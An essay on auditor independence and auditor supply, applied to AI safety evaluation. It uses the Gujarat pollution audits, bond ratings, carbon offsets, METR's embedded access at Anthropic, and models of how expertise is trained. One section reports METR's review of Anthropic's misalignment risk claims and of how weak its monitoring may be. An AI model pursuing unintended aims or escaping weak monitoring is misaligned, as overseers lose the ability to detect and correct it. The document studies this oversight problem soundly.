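The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. The researchers picked about half of them at random for the regulator's new system, which made four changes. The system assigned an auditor to each factory at random. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, high enough to cover the real cost of taking the measurements. Engineers from local colleges visited a random selection of factories soon after the auditor and repeated some of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

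Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of the factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their chimneys, but the engineers' readings showed that 59 per cent did. Far more of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit than real measurements could have produced. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard.

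Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year, with the same instruments. They reported honestly when a central fund paid them and much less honestly when the factory did, so a lack of skill can't explain the false readings.

The factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the cut came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it knew how much they polluted. Gujarat has since adopted random assignment of auditors.

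The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Random assignment may have mattered most, or the second visit may have. This matters for AI because the visits and the accuracy bonus needed someone who could repeat the measurement. An engineer can put a probe in the same chimney a week later and get a similar number if the auditor was honest. Two competent teams that examine an AI company's safety practices may reach different conclusions even if both are honest, and a bonus for agreeing with the second team might mainly teach the first to guess what the second will say. In Gujarat, the engineers at least could check the quality of an audit, and this helped make the auditors more honest.

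Random assignment also works only if many auditors can do the job about equally well, as they can with chimney readings. Gujarat's auditors also had a right to enter, because the factories needed the audit to stay in good standing with the regulator. An AI company faces no such pressure where the law does not require an audit. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the auditee-pays model can corrupt a measurement, but weaker evidence that changing who pays would be enough to make AI audits honest.

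### Factories, bonds and carbon offsets

The effect also appears outside India and in audits of things other than pollution. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one company. The brand that bought the factory's goods paid for some audits, and the factory paid for others. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid.

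Auditors also reported fewer violations if they had visited the factory before, if they had less training or experience, or if the team was all men. An honest payer would therefore not remove every bias, since an auditor who knows the factory's managers may go easy on them no matter who pays. Nobody assigned the payers at random, though, so brands may have been more likely to pay for audits of factories they already distrusted.

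Bond ratings provide a cleaner comparison. Investors used to pay for ratings, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. In a 2012 paper, John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's, mainly for bonds that would bring in large fees or were of poor quality.

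Carbon offsets are closer to AI in that nobody can observe what the auditor has to judge. A project that protects a forest earns credits for the trees that loggers would otherwise have cut down, and companies buy the credits to offset their emissions. The project's developer chooses and pays an outside auditor to confirm the claim, and the main registries will not issue credits without the auditor's approval. In 2024 Benedict Probst and colleagues reviewed studies of projects that had received credits, all approved by auditors, for almost a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. They estimated that less than 16 per cent of those credits represented real reductions in emissions.

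Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, and Cynthia Giles, who used to run enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, argued in *Science* in 2025 that more auditing of the same kind would not make carbon offsets trustworthy, because auditors tend to favour the firms that select and pay them. They drew on evidence from several industries, including the experiment in Gujarat.

It is hard to know how much of the failure to blame on developers paying their auditors. The registries' rules let developers make generous assumptions about how much forest would have disappeared without their projects, so even an auditor who applied the rules honestly would have approved many worthless credits. But loose rules also let an auditor choose the reading that a paying client prefers and defend it as reasonable. An auditor has at least as much room for interpretation when judging an AI company's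 claim that its safeguards have made a catastrophe unlikely.

### Access as a form of payment

For now, access is a bigger problem than fees for the organisations that evaluate the most capable AI systems. Brundage and colleagues report that philanthropy and payments from developers together fund most of this work. But even a well-funded evaluator needs a company's permission to examine its unreleased models or incident records.

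The company decides how much to show evaluators and when. They seldom get a model more than a few weeks before its release, and sometimes have only days. Brundage and colleagues say that companies nearly always negotiate these arrangements one at a time, in confidential contracts that set the scope of the work and the right to publish. Outsiders who read a favourable evaluation therefore usually can't tell whether the company could have blocked an unfavourable one.

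A company may withhold its next model from an evaluator whose findings embarrass it. Brundage and colleagues warn that this could lead evaluators to soften their conclusions, and several contributors to the paper work for such evaluators, so they know the pressure first-hand. Access may be harder to replace than a fee. An accounting firm that loses a client can look for another among thousands of companies. But only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and an evaluator that loses access to one of them can no longer do that part of its work.

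Some evaluators depend less on access than others. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, wrote in a discussion of outside risk assessment that a ban by the developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat" to his organisation. An evaluator can reduce this dependence by working mostly from public evidence, but it will then miss whatever the companies keep private.

Shlegeris also describes a dilemma in rating companies that refuse access. Suppose an evaluator rates security from 0 to 10 and the average company scores 6. If the evaluator gives each secretive company its best guess, perhaps 5, a company that deserves a 2 benefits from secrecy. If the evaluator gives every secretive company a 1, secrecy no longer helps, but the rating may be badly wrong, and the company's own staff, who know this, will stop taking the evaluator seriously. Something similar happened when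 AI Lab Watch, a website that graded developers, marked Google down for disclosing little about its security. Some Google DeepMind employees said this made the site less credible.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic offered much more access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed giving embedded evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have. Besides confirming a slowdown, they would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how models are trained and the finished models. He committed Anthropic to this immediately and called on governments to require it of other leading companies. He cited the precedent of banking, where regulatory supervisors sometimes work inside a bank alongside its staff.

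The first team came from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace at Anthropic. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian news report, adds that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes and can remove only narrow categories of information agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed content.

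Two critics told Krywko that working alongside the staff could itself compromise the evaluators. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, described auditors who get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and eventually find it hard to criticise people who have become "almost your friends". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also argues that auditors need access to people. The contact that makes an audit informative may therefore make it less independent.

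Bank supervision lends this worry some support. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, examined why the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had missed so many problems before the financial crisis. He found that its examiners deferred to the banks where they were stationed, and one person told him that examiners were captured within three weeks. These examiners had a legal right to be there and salaries that did not depend on the bank's goodwill, whereas embedded AI evaluators have only an agreement with the company.

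Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally have to stay off the audit, and Gyges thinks the same rule might exclude METR from evaluating Anthropic altogether.

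Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a narrower test, that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It names as evaluators SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture had formed a business group with Anthropic to help large companies adopt Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 of its people to use it. Accenture is so large that this work may matter little to its total revenue, but Enron's fees also mattered little to Andersen's. The more relevant question is how the partnership affects the people at Accenture whose careers depend on it.

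### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's public criticism of Anthropic is evidence against the idea that dependence on access silences evaluators. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development.

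A second review, in October, dealt with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from this was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

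Anthropic had the right to veto that review and to cut any part of it, because the work began before the agreement on embedded evaluators. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it cut nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes. This counts in favour of both parties but is less informative about the system, since readers see only the reviews that companies don't veto. A company that expected to block critical reviews could also choose a more lenient evaluator, or none.

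The first results of the closer access appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an attempt to establish how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to give its overall conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

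Shlegeris calls this kind of arrangement "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean to imply wrongdoing. An evaluator uses private facts to reach a conclusion it can share. Readers can see how much evidence is missing, which most readers of audits can't. But they can't check whether that evidence supports the conclusion, so they have to rely on METR's competence and independence.

In a companion review published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold that Anthropic uses as an early warning, a finding that an evaluator eager to please the company would probably have left out.

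METR's funding helps explain its frankness. METR says donations fund its work. AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, but Anthropic isn't a source of income for METR the way Enron was for Andersen's Houston office. METR's donors presumably want it to find problems, so publicly criticizing Anthropic may even help it raise money.

The rules on donors are less clear. METR's Every.org donation page says that it can't accept money from employees of leading AI companies, or at their direction. In an undated forum post under the name elizabethbarnes, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. The donation page mentions work from 2026, so METR may have tightened the rule since Barnes wrote her post. An outsider can't easily check this, because the confidentiality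 policy that METR (2026) describes covers information about METR's funding and its relationships with AI companies, as well as the companies' secrets.

METR has also become more independent. Companies had to review and approve its earlier reports, but they had no such right over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. Having four competitors involved helps, because a company that withdrew in anger would have been conspicuous.

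An evaluator that depends on a company for access can criticise it in public and get more access afterwards. This is evidence against the strongest version of the worry, but it comes from one evaluator with donors, a reputation for candour and a client that had just publicly promised to accept scrutiny. In both the October and November reviews, METR also agreed that the risk was low, which is probably the conclusion that matters most to Anthropic. The real test will be what happens when an embedded evaluator concludes that a company should stop doing something profitable.

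### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues list several possible payers, including insurers, large business users, an industry-wide levy and a fund that a regulator administers. They do not recommend any of them yet, because there is so little evidence on how well each works. Comparing them is easier if paying the auditor is treated separately from choosing it and giving it access. Andersen depended on Enron for all three. METR takes no fee from Anthropic but still depends on Anthropic to choose it and give it access.

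Insurers have a reason to want accurate information about a developer's risks, because they pay the claims. AI Frontiers argues for requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance instead of relying on licensed private bodies that the developers would choose and pay. If insurance were compulsory, insurers could also demand access, because a developer that refused an inspection couldn't get a policy. But AI policies have low limits, so insurers have little stake in the largest failures. An insurer competing for a large developer's business might also go easy on inspections, much as an auditor goes easy on findings.

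Large business users would each rather let the others pay for an AI audit, and the developer would still decide what to disclose. For decades, investors paid for bond ratings, but the agencies began charging issuers around the time cheap photocopying made it hard to keep ratings from people who hadn't paid. A published AI audit would be at least as easy to copy.

A levy prevents free riding by making every developer contribute. It need not be large. If developers with combined sales of 100bn dollars a year paid 0.1 per cent, it would raise 100m dollars, somewhat more than the annual funding of Britain's AI Security Institute, which Brundage and colleagues put at £66m. No developer could reduce its payment by finding a friendlier auditor. But if an industry association ran the levy, the developers would jointly control the budget and might agree that they didn't want very thorough audits.

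A fund controlled by a regulator can also remove the developer's power to choose its auditor, as happened with audited firms in Gujarat. The United States nearly tried this for bond ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a proposal by Senator Al Franken under which a board would have assigned agencies to rate certain complex securities. Congress replaced it with a study, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies. One objection is that an agency assigned work by a board no longer has to earn it. If only three evaluators were good enough to examine the leading AI companies and one was careless, random assignment would send it a third of the work however badly it did. The regulator would have to judge the evaluators' quality itself, and ministers who wanted the industry to grow might prefer that it didn't check too closely.

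Philanthropy has supported the most outspoken evaluators so far. It can pay for work that no client has ordered, and a developer can't cut it off directly. But the sums depend on the donors' interest and wealth rather than the number of systems that need checking. Barnes wrote in her post that fundraising limited METR's recruitment, especially given what AI companies were offering to pay. As these companies become more valuable, their employees will probably make up a larger share of the people willing and able to fund AI safety work. An evaluator will then have to turn down a good deal of money or accept a tie to the companies it examines.

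Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared auditing in nine other settings, such as aviation and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They expect auditors to be lenient when the auditee selects them and to compete on quality when a public body appoints them, because in both cases the auditors want to be chosen again. The paper summarizes earlier research and does not measure how well each system worked. It found that governments tended to do more of the checking themselves where failures could harm many outsiders, verification was costly and the information was sensitive.

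On that basis, Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies take a direct part in tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors, under public oversight, would do most of the output tests and reviews of company procedures. Government examiners don't depend on the developer's fees, and a law can give them a right of entry. They may still come to defer to the company, as the bank examiners in New York did. A large jurisdiction might also need hundreds of examiners. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time for the specialised non-profits and government institutes that assess the most capable systems.

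## Whether the supply of experts grows with demand

Suppose the specialist with twenty clients recruits 40 of the engineers who lost their jobs when those clients cut their review teams. This works well for some years because the engineers have already learned to review software by doing it. But outsourcing has only moved existing reviewers to a new employer, and the clients no longer hire and train juniors as they used to. If 5 per cent of the engineers retire each year and nobody replaces them, only 24 will be left after ten years.

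The specialist firm would need to train only about two people a year to prevent this, and its concentration of experts may make it an excellent place to learn. Whether it pays for the training depends on how much of the benefit it expects to keep.

### Who pays to train a reviewer

In *Human Capital* (1964), the economist Gary Becker separated *specific* training, which is useful only at the firm that gives it, from *general* training, which is useful elsewhere too. Most of what a reviewer learns is general. Suppose the training costs 60,000 and raises the value of a reviewer's work by 100,000 over the following years. If employers compete freely, a rival will offer the trained reviewer the full 100,000 in extra pay. The firm that paid for the training must match the offer or lose the reviewer, and either way it recovers none of the 60,000.

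Becker concluded that trainees would pay for the training themselves. A trainee stands to gain 40,000 and can pay by accepting low wages while learning, as apprentices have done for centuries. This fails when trainees can't live on those wages and can't borrow because a skill can't serve as collateral.

Many firms do pay for general training, however. German companies, for example, were paying much of the cost of apprenticeships that taught skills other employers could use. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke tried to explain this in papers published in 1998 and 1999. They argued that training often raises a worker's output by more than it raises the wage other employers will offer, because changing jobs is difficult or expensive, or because outsiders can't tell a good worker from a bad one. They found that apprentices who left to do military service later earned more than those who stayed,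 which suggests that companies were paying the good workers they kept less than they were worth.

In the example, suppose the reviewer's pay rises by only 30,000. If the reviewer stays, the firm keeps 70,000 of the 100,000 that training yields, which more than covers the 60,000 cost. But if half the trainees leave, the firm can expect only 35,000 from each one, so it won't train anybody, even though the training is worth more than it costs. It will train only if at least 86 per cent of trainees stay. An employer who hired a leaver would keep the 70,000 without having paid for the training. The part of the benefit that goes to other employers or to society, and not to the firm that paid, is called the *training externality*.

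Higher fees can solve this problem, as the market reply expects. If fees double the value of a trained reviewer to 200,000 and pay rises by 60,000, the firm keeps 140,000 on each reviewer who stays. It can then lose half its trainees and still profit from training. But a shortage also gives rivals more reason to poach, and if only 40 per cent stayed, the firm would again refuse to train. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether the supply premise holds, because that depends on how quickly pay and turnover rise with fees.

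Large accounting firms also gain clients through people who leave. *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) describes how they train thousands of graduates a year in Britain, knowing that many will leave. The leavers rise at companies that have no such programmes, and some of those companies become clients. A small AI audit firm can hardly count on gaining clients this way. The practice can also make audits less honest, as at Waste Management, where former Andersen auditors held the top finance jobs for years while Andersen approved the accounts.

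### The Missing Junior Loop

So far, the example assumes that a firm willing to pay can still find work from which juniors will learn. Catalini and colleagues argue that automation removes that work, and they call the result the "Missing Junior Loop". In their model, expertise is a stock that changes each year as follows, with simpler letters than the paper's:

change in S = δ × E^γ × (P + σV)^(1−γ) − dS

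S is the stock of human expertise, E is time spent on education, P is time spent on routine work, and V is time spent practising in simulations. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how much an hour of simulation teaches compared with an hour of real work. The number γ, also between 0 and 1, is the importance of theory relative to practice. The overall speed of learning is δ, and d is the share of expertise lost each year.

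In this argument, AI agents become cheaper than junior staff for routine work, so firms stop giving that work to people and P falls. New expertise then arrives more slowly, while existing expertise wears out as fast as before. The stock of expertise therefore shrinks just as the growing volume of automated work makes it more valuable.

As an invented example, suppose δ is 1, γ is 0.5 and d is 0.1, with no simulation. If E and P are both 1, the inflow is 1 a year, which exactly maintains a stock of 10. If firms then automate three quarters of the routine work, P falls to 0.25 and the inflow to 0.5. The stock drops to 9.5 after a year and about 6.7 after ten, and eventually approaches 5. Education would have to quadruple to make up for the lost practice. If P fell to zero, no amount of education would help, because the formula multiplies the two.

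Simulation could fill the gap. If an hour of it teaches half as much as an hour of real work, adding 1.5 units of simulation restores the original inflow. Catalini and colleagues think AI could generate personalised practice that teaches better than most on-the-job training. But they point out that juniors would go from earning while they learn to "paying to practice". This brings back Becker's problem, since trainees who produce nothing useful can't pay for their training by working for low wages.

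The model assumes that no one can become an expert without practice, and the paper does not estimate γ, σ or d for any profession. The model also treats routine work as the source of expertise, although some routine work may teach very little. A trainee accountant who has matched 5,000 invoices to payments probably learned most of what the task could teach from the first few hundred.

Catalini and colleagues add a second mechanism, the "Codifier's Curse", which affects existing experts. Each time an expert corrects an AI system, someone can record the correction and use it to train the next system. Experts as a group might do better to withhold this knowledge, but if one of them refuses to sell it, a competitor will. This may also discourage newcomers. A student who expects ten years of training to lead to five years of good pay might reasonably choose another career, however high fees are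 this year.

### The same number of juniors with worse teachers

Firms could keep hiring as many juniors as ever and still pass on less expertise. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, shows how this can happen in a model where people work for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts differ in skill. Novices start out identical, and each becomes as skilled as the expert they worked for.

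Producing anything requires one expert and N units of routine work. Machines can do I of these units, and novices do the other N − I. There are as many novices as experts, but each working expert needs more than one novice, so only some experts can find enough staff. The best experts do, because novices will accept lower pay to learn from them. With N = 2.7 and I = 1, each expert needs 1.7 novices, so the top 59 per cent of experts (1/1.7) train the whole next generation. The methods of the worst 41 per cent are lost, and average skill rises.

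Suppose machines take over another 0.5 units of the work. Each expert then needs only 1.2 novices, and the novices whom the best experts no longer hire work for weaker ones. Every novice still has a job, but the top 83 per cent of experts (1/1.2) now do the training, so more mediocre practice survives.

In the model, output grows by a factor of (N − I)^θ each period, where θ is between 0 and 1 and is larger when there are more exceptionally skilled experts. If machines take over a further Δ units, the factor falls to (N − I − Δ)^θ. As long as N − I − Δ is greater than 1, growth slows but continues, and entry-level employment doesn't change. If N − I − Δ is below 1, some novices can't find work.

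With θ = 0.5, Ide's illustrative value, the extra automation cuts growth from about 30 to 10 per cent a period. Output first jumps by 68 per cent, because the machines are twice as productive as novices and because more experts can now work. By the third period after the change, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the extra automation. Managers who judged the change by its early results would therefore wrongly consider it a success.

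Novices would like to prevent this by paying the best experts to take them on, but they have no savings, can't borrow against future skill, and can't accept a wage below zero. The best experts therefore ignore part of the value of their teaching when they decide how much to automate. Ide cites Becker for this financing problem.

Automation can also have the opposite effect. Suppose a senior auditor runs two audits with six juniors on each, and software cuts the number needed to four per audit. If the software also saves the auditor enough time to run four audits, 16 juniors learn from the auditor instead of 12. Ide finds that growth can then speed up. The auditor saves too little time for this if the machines are barely better than novices, or if supervising the remaining people takes up most of the day.

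Outsourcing review to a specialist firm brings the best reviewers together in one place. If the firm has several juniors work alongside each of them, it may pass on expertise better than twenty separate teams did. If it relies on software and employs hardly any juniors, it will separate the best teachers from the people who need to learn from them.

Ide's model is about skill in general and does not treat checking separately. It also assumes that novices copy their mentors perfectly and that experts' skills have no upper limit. Some direct evidence supports its premise that people learn from nearby colleagues. Ide cites research on a large American company whose offices closed and later reopened. The research found that young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

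The evidence that AI is displacing juniors is mixed. Of the studies that Ide reviews, one found that junior employment fell by 9 per cent at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to firms that did not, while senior employment held steady. Another found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. But a Danish study found little effect on earnings, and one American study found gains for younger workers. None of this research follows displaced juniors to their next jobs, so nobody has tested whether they end up with worse teachers.

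### Who is becoming an accountant

Accounting is the best place to look for these effects because it has trained its own reviewers for over a century and counts them carefully. The number of newcomers in America fell for years before AI could have had much effect. AICPA (2025), a statement from the American accountants' professional body, reports that 55,152 people earned accounting degrees in the 2023–24 academic year, 6.6 per cent fewer than a year earlier. The number had fallen by 9.6 and 7.4 per cent in the two previous years. Most of these graduates chose their subject before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

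Accounting enrolment has since started growing again. According to AICPA's *U.S. Accounting Undergraduate Enrollment Continues to Outpace Growth Rate for Business Majors* (2026), the number of students studying accounting at four-year institutions rose by 4.8 per cent in spring 2024, 12.7 per cent in 2025 and 8.9 per cent in 2026, to 205,180. Enrolment in all subjects grew by only 1.3 per cent in 2026. More people also took the licensing exam for the first time in 2025 than in any year since 2018 except 2023, when candidates rushed to sit it before the format changed.

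AICPA gives higher starting pay as one reason for the rise in enrolment, along with cheaper routes to a licence and better publicity. AICPA is trying to attract people to the profession, but the enrolment figures come from an independent research centre. The figures support the premise that the supply of experts grows with demand, since a shortage raised pay and more people chose to train. But the response was slow. A student who enrolled in 2024 will graduate in about 2028 and need several more years to become an experienced auditor.

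These students will also need jobs, and the large firms have been offering fewer. In Britain, HRreview's *Big Four accounting firms slash graduate hiring* reports that KPMG's intake of graduates and school leavers fell from 1,399 to 942 and Deloitte's from 1,700 to 1,400. EY's fell by 11 per cent and PwC's by 6 per cent. Oman Observer's *Accountancy firms cull 1,100 graduate positions* puts the total cut at 1,100. In America, Fortune (2025) cited internal documents showing that PwC planned to reduce entry-level hiring by almost a third over three years.

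HRreview attributes the British cuts partly to AI tools that now do repetitive work once given to juniors. *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job* (Stan, 2026) reports a similar account from PwC's American chief executive in August 2026, when the firm was hiring fewer junior accountants and consultants and more data scientists. But PwC's British head, Marco Amitrano, named weak productivity as the biggest single cause of his own firm's smaller intake in 2025 and described businesses as "watching and waiting". *PwC chief* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that by October 2026 PwC's British chief expected junior hiring across the sector to "push back up". If he is right, the economy probably explains a good part of the fall.

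AI and the weak economy may also reduce hiring indirectly. According to Ward-Brennan, both are slowing the departure of trainees once they qualify, and a firm whose trainees stay has fewer places to fill. Firms are also sending work abroad. The *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) from the FRC, Britain's audit regulator, lists new technology and pressure on costs among the reasons firms are changing how they staff audits. It describes some firms abandoning the traditional pyramid of many juniors and a few partners. Remote teams overseas do more of the work and increasingly exercise judgement on complex matters. A junior post cut in London may therefore reappear abroad, where someone else acquires the skill. The published figures don't show how much of the fall each cause explains.

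Graduate hiring looks stronger outside the largest firms. Three quarters of the American firms that hired graduates in 2024 and answered AICPA's survey expected to hire at least as many the next year, though too few firms replied for AICPA to estimate a national total. If graduates are moving from the largest firms to smaller ones, they may face the problem in Ide's model. In the FRC's latest inspections, only half of the audits examined outside the largest firms needed no more than limited improvements, a smaller share than at the largest firms. Graduates at these smaller firms therefore learn from weaker examples on average.

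Large firms reply that juniors can now learn faster. ICAEW's *How Deloitte is reshaping its audit training for the AI age* (2026) describes a redesigned three-year programme for audit graduates in England and Wales, which was due to begin in September 2026 and aims to give them more demanding work sooner. This is plausible, since juniors who don't spend a year matching invoices have time for more instructive work, but it is untested because the first graduates won't finish until 2029.

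### When a law creates demand overnight

Accounting has had a steady stream of clients for decades, but AI auditing might have to grow much faster if governments made it compulsory. Two other fields show what can happen in that situation.

In 2017 the European Union (EU) adopted stricter rules for medical devices, partly because a French company, PIP, had filled breast implants with industrial silicone while holding a valid certificate. Under the new rules, most devices that carry real risk need a certificate from a *notified body*, usually a private company that a national authority has approved. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays it. Certificates issued under the old rules would expire, so thousands of manufacturers needed new ones at about the same time.

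The notified bodies needed new approvals too. Roughly 80 had worked under the old rules in the early 2010s, but only about 20 had approval when the new rules took effect in May 2021, and 36 had it by January 2023. The European Commission reported that month that manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received 1,990 certificates by October 2022. More than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, about 17,000 of them between January and May of that year.

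Higher fees could do little about this in the short run. The law requires anyone who assesses a device's design to have four years of relevant professional experience, including two with that kind of technology. Many people with this experience worked for manufacturers, which needed them to prepare applications. A notified body that hired one of them gained a reviewer, but its clients were then likely to prepare their applications more slowly or less well.

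In March 2023 the EU extended its deadline, allowing most older devices to stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, if their makers applied in time. About 50 notified bodies had approval by 2025. Supply had responded, but eight years after the law's adoption there were still fewer bodies than under the old rules. The comparison is rough because some of the remaining bodies had grown a great deal and some of those that disappeared had done poor work.

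The US Department of Defense had similar trouble with its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Contractors had been allowed to vouch for their own security, and many claimed protections they didn't have. In 2020 the department planned to require outside assessments for all of its roughly 300,000 contractors. It approved the first assessment company in June 2021, but redesigned the scheme a few months later and cut the number of contractors that needed an outside assessment to about 80,000. The final rules took effect only in December 2024 and November 2025, with contracts scheduled to start requiring outside assessments widely in November 2026.

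By late 2025 there were still fewer than 100 approved assessment companies, with several hundred certified assessors in total. The department estimated that 76,598 contractors would need this kind of certificate. Each certificate lasts three years, so contractors would need about 25,500 assessments a year. If there were 600 assessors, and each team of three could finish two assessments a month, they would complete 4,800 a year, less than a fifth of the number needed.

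The government partly caused the shortage. Someone who paid to become an assessor in 2020 may have waited four years or more for regular work, and that delay would make a sensible investor more cautious the next time an official promised a market. Approval was also slow because government inspectors first had to check each assessment company's own security. Without that check, more assessors might have been available sooner, but contractors would have had less reason to trust them.

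In both fields, the government dealt with the queue mainly by delaying or reducing demand. This is safer for a contractor's paperwork than for AI, because an AI system that waits three years for its audit will have been replaced several times by then.

### The people who can evaluate advanced AI

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues counted a few hundred people at specialised non-profits and government institutes, a much smaller base than either of those fields had. They list increasing the number of auditors quickly without losing quality among the most urgent challenges for AI auditing. They propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities. This would show clients which auditors are qualified, but would not by itself train new ones.

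Demand has grown since that estimate, and the six METR employees now working inside Anthropic are an early sign. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need a counterpart for every development role they audit, which would require far larger teams. If five leading developers each had 20 such roles, the audits would occupy 100 people, perhaps a third of everyone now doing this work.

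Most people with this knowledge acquired it by building advanced models, and only a few companies build them. A university can teach the theory, but it usually can't let students train one of the largest models or watch one misbehave before its release. Evaluators therefore have to recruit from the developers they will examine, or train people using access that the developers control. Beth Barnes has said that fundraising limited METR's recruitment, given what AI companies were offering, which suggests that outbidding them is hard.

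A rise in audit fees would help less here than in accounting, because AI companies compete for the same engineers, pay them several times what an evaluator can afford, and have growing incomes. Some people will accept lower pay because they think the work is important, which is how the non-profits have staffed themselves so far. There may be enough of these people for a few voluntary reviews a year. Compulsory audits of every leading developer would need many more, and the experience of notified bodies suggests that there would not be enough by the first deadline.

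### Letting AI do the reviewing

The supply of experts matters less if machines can do the checking. They can in at least one field, mathematics, and the gain there is large. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was right. Hales then led a project to rewrite the proof in a form that a computer could check line by line, and finished in 2014.

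A formal proof checker needs no mathematical insight because it only confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It can do this as reliably for millions of lines as for ten, whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. People still have to make sure that the statement being proved is the one they intended, but that statement may be only a page long even when the proof is vastly longer. The capacity for this kind of review grows with computing power, and the number of experts hardly limits it.

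Engineers can use the same method on software if they can say exactly what the software should do. In the payment example, they could state that a transfer must take as much from one account as it adds to another, and have a computer prove that the program always follows this rule. This would relieve reviewers of some of their most tedious work. The proof would not show that the program detects fraud well. Nor can anyone write a short formal definition of adequate safety practices at a company.

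Financial audits involve both comparing figures and making judgements. According to the FRC's 2026 review, auditors increasingly use AI to score transactions by risk and to match records to evidence, which software can do by comparing figures. The faults that FRC inspectors keep finding are mostly in areas that need judgement and a willingness to challenge the client, such as what an asset is worth or how much to set aside for future losses. Automating the matching may give auditors more time for these judgements, but they will still have to make them.

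It is hard to find out whether AI has made audits better. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest audit firms in Britain approve and monitor their automated tools. Most had established procedures for testing a tool before use, but none formally measured the tools' effect on audit quality. Firms that tracked anything usually counted how many teams used a tool, often because they had to pay for licences. The firms supplied this information in 2024, and some said they were planning to do more.

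KPMG's head of audit quality in Britain, Emily Jefferis, responded that assessing AI's effect on quality was "a subjective matter", according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025). She added that KPMG was close to its target of giving every auditor AI. Her point about subjectivity has some merit, because two inspectors can disagree about a file. But the FRC already grades audits, and firms grade their own, so a firm could at least compare the grades of audits that used an AI tool with those of similar audits that didn't.

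The FRC wrote in July 2026 that some firms had since begun using generative AI to carry out audit procedures and write up the results, and that it expected AI agents to follow soon. But its inspectors had seen only limited use of generative AI in the audits they examined over the previous year. The regulator plans to study how the largest firms control and monitor the technology. Until that study is done, claims that AI has made up for a shortage of auditors rest mostly on the firms' own accounts.

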